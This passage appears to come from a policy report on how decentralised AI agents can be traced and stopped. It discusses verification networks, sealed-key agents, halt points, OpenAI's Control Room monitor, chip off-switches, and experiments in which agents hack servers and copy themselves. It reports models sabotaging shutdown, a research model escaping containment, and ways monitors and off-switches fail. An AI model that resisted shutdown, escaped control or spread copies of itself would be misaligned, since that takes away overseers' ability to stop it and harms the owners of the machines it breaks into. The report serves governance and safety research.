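A machine owner who gets paid per answer can save money by secretly running a smaller model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a way to catch this. Most of them work at Gradient, a company with an interest in such networks. Their system works as follows:

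1. Each machine owner registers a key on a blockchain, states which layers of which model the machine holds, and pays a deposit.
2. A central program called the scheduler receives a request. For each group of layers, it draws lots to choose one machine to do the work and several to check it. Anyone can verify that the draw was fair.
3. The working machine runs its layers and signs a hash of the result. The scheduler adds its own signature and forwards the result to the machine with the next layers.
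4. The checking machines repeat the calculation and publish hashes of their own results.
5. A program on the blockchain picks random positions in those results, and the checkers must reveal their numbers there. A checker whose numbers are too far off loses money from its deposit.

The random test in the last step stops checkers from approving everything without doing the work. The system has to tolerate small differences because GPUs vary in how they round numbers.

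Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it because the checker already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the computing time needed to produce the answer, but their formula gives this figure only if the prompt makes up 1% of the total text. Agents tend to send long prompts and get short replies. If reading a token takes a hundredth as much computing time as writing one, checking a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt would take 17.5% as much time as producing it, and each additional checker would add another 17.5%.

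Dishonest owners could also make up a majority of the checkers by chance. If 30% of a large network is dishonest and the scheduler draws five checkers, this happens about 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore allow one appeal per dispute, to a newly drawn group. They argue that honest owners then need a majority only in the network as a whole, because cheats would expect to lose the appeal.

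If the example agent's network had used VeriLLM, the manufacturer could learn that the advertised model produced the order from the prompt it received. This would rule out the possibility that a machine owner had substituted a worse model. A false note in the agent's memory could still have caused the order, since the model would process a false note just as correctly as a true one. VeriLLM also would not show who sent the prompt or what the agent did with the answer. The signatures belong to the machine owners who did the computing, and these owners are identified only by keys with deposits, much like the wallets behind ERC-8004 identities.

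The blockchain record could still help an investigator who already has the prompt. VeriLLM ties each draw to a hash of the request. If the investigator found the prompt in the program's log in Germany, they could compute its hash and search the record for it. A match would confirm that the network had handled the prompt. Nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash, however.

### What a machine's owner can see, refuse and record

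The owner of the first machine in a Petals chain can recover the prompt fairly easily, because the user's computer converts tokens into numbers with a table that anyone who downloads the open-weight model also has. Owners further along the chain see numbers that are harder to turn back into text, but this doesn't guarantee secrecy. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exo, which runs models on groups of consumer devices, and several similar systems also don't treat privacy as a primary goal.

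An owner who rents out a whole machine without a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read nearly everything on it, including the customer's passwords. With a TEE, the owner sees only how hard the machine is working and how much encrypted data goes in and out.

Any owner can switch off their machine, but refusing only the harmful requests requires knowing which ones they are. VeriLLM deliberately makes this harder. Owners can't tell whether their machine is answering a request or checking another machine's answer, which prevents them from cheating only when they aren't being checked. It also prevents owners with moral objections from choosing which requests to serve. A market host could reject a wallet, but the customer can create another one for free.

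Most owners could record little except times, amounts of data, payments, and the address of whoever contacted them. In VeriLLM every result passes through the scheduler, so a machine owner would usually know only the scheduler's address. The scheduler handles the prompt and the answer and stores the intermediate results. The scheduler's operator would be the obvious person for the manufacturer to ask for records from such a network.

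### Testing the claim that nobody is in control

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong argue that decentralised AI defeats ordinary regulation because sometimes nobody can find a responsible person, and sometimes the person is known but can't change or stop the system. Their example is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the service kept running.

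However, Tornado Cash is a weak guide to AI agents. It is a small program that thousands of computers store as part of the blockchain, and its users pay for each use. A large AI model is much too expensive to run that way, so it runs on particular machines that people have to power and pay for.

Outsiders also restricted Tornado Cash. After the US government sanctioned it in 2022, Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged coin USDC, froze the USDC at the sanctioned addresses. By the end of that year, most new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out sanctioned transactions, though these still got through after some delay because other operators accepted them. A second paper, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), is therefore wrong that the operators who add transactions to a blockchain can't exclude particular programs without breaking its rules. Each operator may leave out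 a transaction, although none can block a program alone.

AI networks have more obvious points of control. VeriLLM describes its scheduler as "logically centralized". The scheduler's operator can't secretly rig the draw, but could drop a request or refuse a customer. The people who maintain a network's software could add a list of blocked wallets to the next update, and many machine owners would probably install it without much thought. Customers may depend on a website that one company runs. If the network has its own crypto token, exchanges can stop trading it, and a few large holders may be able to outvote everyone else. The hosts range from people with a computer at home to operators of data centres, which have addresses and electricity contracts.

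None of these people can remove one agent from every network. The example agent could move from Akash to io.net, and owners who dislike an update can keep running the old software. A change the maintainers make to the software also affects every customer, not just the one running the agent. But there are still people to contact. Hu and Rong seem to accept this, because they want to build limits into the networks' own rules, which only works if somebody can influence the people who write those rules.

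### Agents with sealed keys

Some developers try to build an agent that even they can't control. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment with an agent called TEE_HEE, which had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The developers wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts.

The agent's program ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where it generated the wallet's secret key and never released it. Giving the program sole control of the X account took more work because a human had to open the account. The developers gave the program the passwords for the X account and for an email account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that only the program had. It then changed the X password, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all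 existing sessions. After that, the developers could no longer log in or reset the password.

Outsiders can check this because a TEE produces an attestation, a signed statement of what is running inside it. The processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel, the chip's maker. Anyone can download the agent's published code, compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. The attestation also contained the name of the X account, and the program could produce that attestation only after taking over the account.

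This is strong evidence that a particular program took an action. If the example agent's signing key were sealed this way, the Delaware company would find it harder to claim that a thief had signed the order. But the attestation doesn't identify who launched the agent, and anonymous developers could produce one as valid as Nous Research's.

An agent with sealed keys also depends on many other people. Nous Research admits that it could have unplugged the machine running TEE_HEE. TEE_HEE got its answers from a model through OpenRouter, which could have cut off access or altered the answers. Intel can't stop a program inside a TEE, but it can declare a processor's keys untrustworthy, and careful counterparties would then reject that processor's attestations. If the only copy of a key is in one machine, the agent loses its wallet and accounts when that machine breaks. A durable agent therefore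 needs a service that can move its keys to another TEE, and somebody has to run that service.

The seal can also fail. Wang and colleagues mention attacks that reveal secrets through the timing of a processor's memory use. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract keys from Intel and AMD TEEs. The attacker needs physical access to the machine to place a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and the memory. A host who wanted to take over a sealed agent would have that access.

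Money is another weak point. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of design fiction, describes an agent that can't die but can go bankrupt, and that anybody can revive decades later by topping up its wallet. This could be true of a small program stored on a blockchain, but an agent on a rented machine comes back only if somebody has kept its program, memory and keys. Hu and Fangting expect that control over ownerless agents would move to the services around them. Websites could delist an agent, issuers of dollar-pegged coins could freeze its money, and data feeds could block it.

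### What happened in Spore.fun

The most ambitious public trial so far is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for four months for *Spore in the Wild* (2025), reading the original agent's posts, tracing payments and interviewing two developers. Each agent ran in a TEE and launched its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value comes mostly from jokes and publicity. The agent promoted the coin on X and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with random changes to their settings. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself.

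The basic mechanism worked, in that software created 13 descendants of the original agent over four generations. By 18 May 2025, however, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Outsiders had much more influence than the design suggests. Automated traders called snipers bought up new coins the moment they appeared, which drove away other buyers, and the developers had to change the launch procedure twice. Internet trolls repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began to use it. X capped the number of posts, required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend the agents at any time. Owners of an agent's coin could vote on the characteristics and purpose of the agent's offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

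Two papers give conflicting accounts of whether the developers could stop the agents. *Spore in the Wild* states that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents*, published eight months later, Hu and Rong state that even the original developers can't terminate an agent once it is running. The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers, while the later paper uses Spore.fun only as an illustration. The developers could have removed the switch in between, but *Sovereign Agents* doesn't mention this.

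The agents paid their own bills, but with money from people speculating on their coins, and that income dwindled when interest in the coins faded. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a steadier arrangement, not yet a working system, in which agents would earn cryptocurrency by selling services and bid for computing from their own wallets. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 commentary, predicts that self-funding agents with no single point of shutdown will eventually exist. It also points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not of this kind, since they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computing power.

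### The case for these networks and the accountability objection

Supporters of these networks have some good reasons. Wang and colleagues worry that a few large companies control who can use powerful models and can see what everybody does with them. A network without accounts could serve a dissident whom a government wants to cut off, or somebody in a country where the large companies don't operate. Sharing hardware does improve access for people with modest machines. Borzunov and colleagues found that Petals was about ten times faster than running the same model on one machine that keeps swapping layers in and out of memory.

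The privacy argument is stronger for some networks than others. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect a customer from the machine's owner, but Petals exposes prompts to strangers, which may well be worse than trusting a large cloud company with a reputation to lose. Xu's best argument is that cards don't suit very small payments, since a model call might cost a tenth of a cent and a card payment has a minimum fee of about 30 cents.

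The objection is that nobody answers for what the agent does. *Sovereign Agents* argues that everyone involved has a decent excuse. The cable company doesn't read the traffic, the machine's owner can't see into the TEE, the chipmaker designed the TEE to keep itself out, and the agent can't be sued because it isn't a legal person. This is convincing about the suppliers, but the paper gives too little attention to the deployer. Somebody wrote the agent's program, chose to seal it and usually paid the first bill. Spore.fun's developers were easy to find and gave interviews. The excuses become a serious problem when the deployer is anonymous, has died or has lost the means to intervene.

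Most of the benefits don't require an agent that nobody can override. The Delaware company could keep a key that stops the agent and still use idle GPUs, hide its prompts from the GPUs' owners and pay a tenth of a cent at a time. Giving up the key makes sense only for someone who expects to be forced to use it or who wants to prove that no human is in charge. Nous Research wanted to prove that no human was in charge of TEE_HEE, but still programmed it to hand back its passwords after seven days.

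## The points at which a split agent can be stopped

While the manufacturer in Brazil works out whom to bill, the example agent is still running and may order more parts. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez lists six halt sites, or points where somebody can interrupt a running agent: the model, the interfaces the agent program uses to reach tools and services, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the hardware beneath them, and the power supply.

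Perez doesn't present the list as complete. A footnote adds another site, a shared software repository that OpenAI's agents used to send each other messages in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read from it.

The last three rows of the table (credentials, money and memory) add to Perez's list. Perez mentions revoking a credential as one way to stop the program, but the table lists credentials, money and memory separately because an agent's credentials, wallet and memory can each have a different controller. The times are rough estimates and start when the controller decides to act.

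| Halt site | Who controls it | How fast a stop acts | What survives | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, unless it is open-weight | Minutes to hours | Instructions the model has already issued | Everyone else who uses the model |
| Interfaces to tools | Deployer, or the company behind the tool | Seconds to minutes | The program, which may retry or find another tool | Anyone who shares the deployer's access |
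| Program's server | Deployer or server firm | Seconds to minutes | The code, which can start elsewhere | Users of other programs on the server |
| Model's servers | Whoever hosts the model | Seconds to minutes | The program, and tool calls already made | The host's other customers, if it can't single out the agent |
| Hardware | The machine's owner; with a built-in off-switch, a chipmaker or regulator | Seconds for the owner; days or more for an expiring licence | The program and model, on other chips | Everyone whose work shares the chip |
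| Power supply | Data centre or electricity company | Instantly, unless there is backup power | Anything stored elsewhere; logs may be damaged | Everyone who uses the building's machines |
| Credentials | The services that issued them | Seconds, or at expiry if nobody checks for revocation | The program, and its access to other services | Users of other programs with the same key |
| Money | Holder of the wallet's key; for some coins, the issuer | Days or weeks, until prepaid credit runs out | Anything already paid for | Anyone else the wallet pays |
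| Memory | Storage company | Seconds | The program, with any notes it has already loaded | The deployer, which may need the records |

Perez says the model's provider usually controls both the model and its servers. That is true of a proprietary model whose developer also hosts it. The example agent's model is open-weight, so its developer can't withdraw it, and the servers belong to machine owners in several countries.

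Withdrawing a proprietary model can harm many people who have nothing to do with the problem. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July.

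An electricity company couldn't stop the agent quickly by cutting a data centre's power, because data centres usually have batteries and generators that can run them for a day or more. Somebody inside the data centre would have to switch off the right machine.

The list leaves out telling the agent to stop, because the agent may resist. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and a benchmark of more realistic ones found a rate of about 16%. An agent may also obey anyone who asks. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its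 administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A reliable stop therefore has to act on something the model can't influence, such as the program's access to an email account.

### When a stop succeeds

An agent keeps running as long as every function it needs has at least one working supplier. To stop it, somebody has to stop all the suppliers of at least one function. If each function has three suppliers, the agent will still run after two suppliers of every function have been stopped.

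Suppose the example agent's program can send its prompts to any of three interchangeable model hosts, and each host independently has a 70% chance of complying within a day with a request to stop. The chance that all three comply in that time is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. With five hosts it would be 17%, and with ten, 3%.

Approaching the suppliers of a second function helps too. If the German server firm also complies with probability 0.7, and the program has no other server ready, the agent stops when either the server firm or all three model hosts comply. The chance of that is 1 − (0.3 × 0.657), or about 80%. Asking the server firm alone would have a 70% chance of stopping the agent, so the three requests to the model hosts add only about ten percentage points.

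Real hosts are unlikely to decide independently. If they all follow the same guidance, such as an announcement by the people who maintain the network's software, the chance that all three comply could be as high as 70%. If one of them advertises that it ignores such requests, the chance is close to zero.

This calculation also treats the list of suppliers as fixed, which is reasonable for an hour but not for a week, because the Delaware company could rent a new server from any of hundreds of firms. Over longer periods, the time it takes to replace a supplier matters more than the number of suppliers. If finding and stopping each supplier takes a time *s*, and the company then takes a time *r* to replace it, the agent is out of action for a fraction *r*/(*r* + *s*) of the time. That fraction is 2% for a server that takes a day to stop and half an hour to replace, and about 88% for an account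 that takes a day to revoke and a week to replace.

By this measure, most parts of the example agent are poor targets, because the company can quickly replace the server, the model hosts, the email account and the wallet. Cutting off the agent's money would not have affected this order anyway, since the agent never paid for the parts.

The memory in Singapore is the hardest part of the agent to replace, because nobody can recreate its notes if the company has no backup. But the agent could still place orders without them. It might even order the same parts twice, since it would have no record of the first order.

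The Delaware company is harder to replace than any of the parts. It rents the servers, renews the credentials and funds the wallet, so every repair depends on it unless it has given the agent the means to do these things alone. It can also stop the agent within minutes once it learns about the order, so an email to the company may achieve more than legal demands to several infrastructure firms. This is a reason to trace an agent even when the immediate aim is only to stop it.

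If nobody can find the company, or it refuses, the German server is the best place to start. It holds both the program and the credentials, so switching it off stops the agent at once. Revoking the credentials would then slow a restart elsewhere.

### What continues after a partial stop

Stopping the agent does not cancel the order it sent to the manufacturer. The manufacturer will keep cutting steel until somebody writes to cancel the order.

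Perez proposes that the law require a waiting period before certain actions become irreversible. In Ramil and colleagues' example, such a period gave the trading bot's owner time to revoke its authority. A 24-hour hold on large purchases would have given the Delaware company time to notice the order and withdraw it before the manufacturer bought anything. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where the delay itself is dangerous, such as when a hospital orders blood.

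Agents can also restart automatically. Server software commonly restarts a program that ends unexpectedly, so that it recovers from crashes. If the server firm only ends the agent's process, the agent could be running again within seconds. A timer might also start it every morning, possibly from a different company's machine. Whoever stops the agent needs to remove the restart rules and timers before ending the process.

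An agent may have started other agents and given them part of its work. A child agent with its own server and keys keeps running when its parent stops. If the child's permissions derive from the parent's, revoking the parent's permissions can also disable the child's, but only at services that check where a permission came from. A child that is a full copy of its parent is harder to stop because it can make more copies.

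Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than letting the agent finish. If the example agent cancels the company's regular supplier and halts before confirming a new one, the company's factory has no parts on the way. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where a sudden loss of power can release the heat and pressure that the running process was containing. A machinery standard distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

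A controlled stop for an agent would mean completing or reversing the current transaction and refusing any new one. This suits an agent that has made an honest mistake. But if somebody is using the agent for fraud, completing the current transaction may cause the harm that the stop is supposed to prevent.

### The order of the steps

None of the laws and frameworks that Perez surveyed sets an order for the steps in stopping an agent. The order matters because a step taken too early can destroy evidence or leave a task half finished, and a step taken too late gives the agent time to do more damage.

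| Step | Reason to do it early | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Later steps can destroy it | The agent continues to act in the meantime |
| Cut off tools | This prevents new effects outside the server | It can interrupt a transaction halfway |
| Revoke keys | This also disables copies that use the same keys | It may warn a dishonest owner |
| Stop processes | This ends model calls and spending | It erases whatever was only in the server's working memory |
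| Secure the agent's memory | Nobody can then alter the notes or restart from them | An agent that is still running may repeat actions it has no record of |

This sequence works well for the example agent. If it places one order a week, the chance that it places another during the ten minutes spent copying the German server's disk and working memory is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that sends 100 attack requests a minute would send 1,000 more in that time, so its tools should be cut off first. A single network rule on the server can block all outgoing traffic while the process keeps running, so the evidence in its working memory can still be copied.

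Blocking traffic at the server is usually quicker than revoking keys, because each service has to revoke its own. The services still have to revoke the keys, since a copied key works from any other server. The storage company in Singapore should copy and lock the agent's notes rather than delete them, since they are evidence and the Delaware company may need them to find out what else the agent ordered.

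With a split agent, nobody can carry out the whole sequence alone. The German firm can copy the disk, block traffic and end the process, but it can't revoke a key that an email service issued. If the Singapore company acts first because its staff start work earlier, the agent may run without its notes for several hours. Perez wants an interruption plan that, before the agent starts work, binds everyone who would have to help stop it. The Delaware company could write such a plan into its contracts with the server firm and the storage company. It would have more trouble binding the machine owners in the network, who may not know that they serve the agent.

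### OpenAI's 35-second stop

Stopping is much faster when one company runs everything. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs across OpenAI's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
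2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary copy of the permissions that can be slightly out of date. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the system is working again.

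The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an internal research model got out of a restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A 35-second halt would have prevented nearly all of those two and a half hours, but not the up to 15 minutes before the alert.

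Control Room is fast because all the jobs it covers get their output from software that OpenAI controls, and that software checks a single list. The example agent's model hosts don't share a list, and they have no job number to put on one. They can identify the agent only by its wallet, which it can replace for free.

Machine owners who earn money from each answer also have less reason than OpenAI to refuse requests when the list is unavailable. When Control Room breaks down, OpenAI loses some research time, which it can accept for the sake of safety. A machine owner would lose income whenever somebody else's server failed, and could avoid the loss by skipping the check.

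A network with a central scheduler, such as VeriLLM's, could build something similar, but the agent could then move to another network. OpenAI's system halts only a model's output, so a tool call already under way can still go through. It also covers only research, and OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

### Off-switches built into chips

Because an agent can change hosts so easily, a mechanism in the chips themselves that could stop it would be attractive. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms, mostly to enforce export controls or limit the training of very large models. These usually require the chip's operator to keep renewing a licence.

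*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a chip for a set amount of work, such as a certain number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows down until the operator gets another licence. To request one, the operator sends the licensing authority a random number that the chip has just generated. The authority signs a licence containing that number, and the chip checks the signature before it starts a new count. Each licence is valid for only one random number, so the operator can't reuse it. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because somebody can bring the licence on a storage device.

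*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares the licence to a pause button, since a government could halt work on chips it had already allowed into use by refusing to renew their licences. Perez points out that a chip would then stop unless somebody approved its continued use, which reverses today's default of running until somebody intervenes.

A licence that allows a chip a set number of operations would be slow to stop an agent. Suppose each licence covers a week of work at full speed, and the authority decides to stop a chip just after renewing its licence. A chip training a model around the clock would stop a week later, but one answering an agent's occasional prompts at a tenth of its capacity could run for ten weeks. An expiry date would solve this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't set back.

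The authority would also have to know which chips the agent was using, and these could change every few seconds in a network that picks a new machine for each request. Refusing the licence would also stop everyone else's work on the same chip, so this method makes more sense against a building full of chips used for one illegal purpose than against one purchasing agent.

Many chips would have no such switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects manufacturers to include licensing only in future chips, and probably only if a law or treaty requires it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a quicker route, which is to update the firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. It estimates that existing AI chips could support this within a year if they can verify new firmware, prevent a return to an older version, and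 store data securely when the power is off.

Even if a chip has these features, somebody has to install the update, and an owner who has already paid for the chip has little reason to. Legislators would probably leave out gaming cards and home computers, which can run smaller models. Manufacturers in countries that didn't join the scheme could sell chips without the switch. The agent program runs on an ordinary processor, so it would be unaffected. A licence would be most effective against an agent that needs one of the largest models, since those run well only on large numbers of advanced chips.

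The switch would also be a target for attackers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) warns that an attacker could permanently disable the chips by destroying all the keys used to sign licences, or issue unlimited licences by stealing the keys. An attacker could also cut the chips off from the authority and wait for their licences to run out. In a comparable industrial case in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely.

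Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore contact by satellite or deliver new licences by hand. But a deliberate stop would then also take days. Petrie also suggests dividing the power to sign among several independent parties. If any three of five key-holders can sign a licence, a thief needs three keys to forge one, and a saboteur has to destroy three to block renewals. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder, but losing one key would then disable every chip.

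The legitimate key-holders might also misuse the switch. A government that controlled renewals could threaten to turn off another country's computers during a trade dispute, and foreign buyers would have to consider that risk. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 is not reassuring because, by Perez's account, the government neither published it nor disclosed a specific national-security finding. Giving the five keys to five different governments would reduce this danger, but at least three of them would have to refuse a renewal before any chip stopped.

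## Agents that copy themselves and how copies could be removed

Switching off the German server stops the example agent only if no copy is running elsewhere. An agent with a wallet and permission to rent servers could copy itself openly, because renting a machine and installing software on it is routine. Such a copy costs money every hour and leaves a customer record. Researchers have focused more on agents that copy themselves onto machines without the owners' permission, since those copies require no rent and no provider has a customer record for them.

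### From copying files to breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University published the first widely discussed results in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models a program for running commands and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model ended up running and able to answer. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in nine. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it had tested could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights.

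The agents already had access to the machine and the files, so they only had to copy a folder, start a program and fix any errors, which an ordinary script can also do. RepliBench, a set of tests published by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2025, also covers the harder parts. It separately tests whether a model can obtain resources, get a copy of its weights out, install the copy on a new machine and keep it running there. The five leading models tested did well on many of these tasks, but the researchers judged that none was yet a credible threat.

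The non-profit Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes over 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a server, find a password there, copy a model and an agent program onto it, and get the new copy to answer questions. The researchers planted one simple weakness in each server and told the agent which server to attack, but the agent had to find the weakness itself.

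| Model in control | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

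Air and colleagues' headline percentages leave out refusals. This is reasonable for measuring ability, because rewording the task often got a model to cooperate, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own, which stay on their developers' servers. Each successful run counted in the 81% therefore produced a Qwen agent rather than another Claude, and that agent would complete the next copy far less often than Claude had.

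Most of the failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but only 19% ended in a working copy. It was supposed to hand off the copying to a second agent, which often never started or never found the model's files. Better software around the model could probably fix many of these failures. Newer models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in only 6% of runs.

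Copies can make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada, and its copies broke into machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. An investigator would have needed help from companies in three more countries before the Canadian provider's staff had read a complaint.

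However, this was a single completed chain. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. Air and colleagues began each stage from a copy that had worked. If they had let each attempt continue unaided, only about one in a thousand would have completed all three stages (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), though a real attacker would retry.

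In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Toronto, tested an AI agent that acts as a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, including servers, office computers and household devices. Over 15 seven-day runs, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It also exploited three weaknesses that had become public only after its model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

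The Toronto worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. Guan and colleagues correctly conclude that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop its spread. GPU machines are still much better targets for defenders than other devices, because a copy on a security camera, for example, can't plan anything once defenders have cleaned every GPU machine it can reach.

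### Anthropic's television boxes

GPU servers are fairly rare, and most have someone looking after them. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, examined whether agents could run on cheap household devices instead. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion weights, among them because no single box had enough memory for the whole model.

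Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent that writes 500 tokens at each step could take about 67 steps a day, or fewer if it also needs time to read its instructions. That might be enough for a very patient attacker. The researchers had also divided the model among the boxes by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), so it hadn't installed itself.

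In a separate test of spreading, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that with GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion weights, so the copies were again much weaker than the model that made them.

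Smaller models could do most of the steps individually, but they made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order. A model with 9 billion weights got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When earlier copies left notes about what had worked, small models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Nobody has combined the two experiments. GLM-5.2 can spread but is far too large for television boxes, and models that fit on them can't yet spread on their own. Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026. Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on the computer that controls his lights. Given a list of three devices, the model tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist.

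Botnets, networks of hijacked devices, give an idea of the possible scale. One, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 puts their combined speed at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to 40 H100 GPUs, but the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group would give only 52,000. Either way, a record-sized population would have about as much computing power as a few dozen modern chips, so it would not be a very powerful AI system, though its owners would be hard to reach.

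### Artificial targets and visible traffic

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to the Anthropic experiment because the researchers used their own software to launch the agents and instructed them to spread, and because the target machines required no password. Kurtzer concluded that the test "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged that the unlocked machines make their results an upper bound, and that nobody yet has a full rogue replicator.

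Palisade's servers were easy targets too. Each had one weakness, no further defences, and a password stored where an intruder would find it. In the chain across four countries, each machine already had the address of the next one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers reachable from the internet that have a suitable GPU and are weak enough to break into. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, and that the new element is a language model running on the captured machine.

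These objections are fair when applied to the break-ins, but they matter less for the rest of the process, because moving and starting a model works the same way however the agent got in. Some real targets are also poorly protected. Criminals built Kimwolf from devices in people's homes, and many of those devices had little more protection than the test machines.

Another objection is that somebody would notice the traffic. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and sending them in an hour requires a steady 264 megabits a second. AIport's *Monday Brief* (2026) relays one expert's comparison of such a transfer to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. Sending that much data to an unfamiliar machine would stand out in an ordinary office, but it might not in a data centre that handles AI models all day. Some of Palisade's agents also downloaded the weights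 from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, which looks like legitimate customer activity.

The argument that network traffic would reveal a copy also gets weaker as models get smaller. Saxton's model was a 768-megabyte file, smaller than many films. For now, though, models small enough to move unnoticed also make mistakes such as trying to turn on lights that don't exist.

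### Ability and inclination

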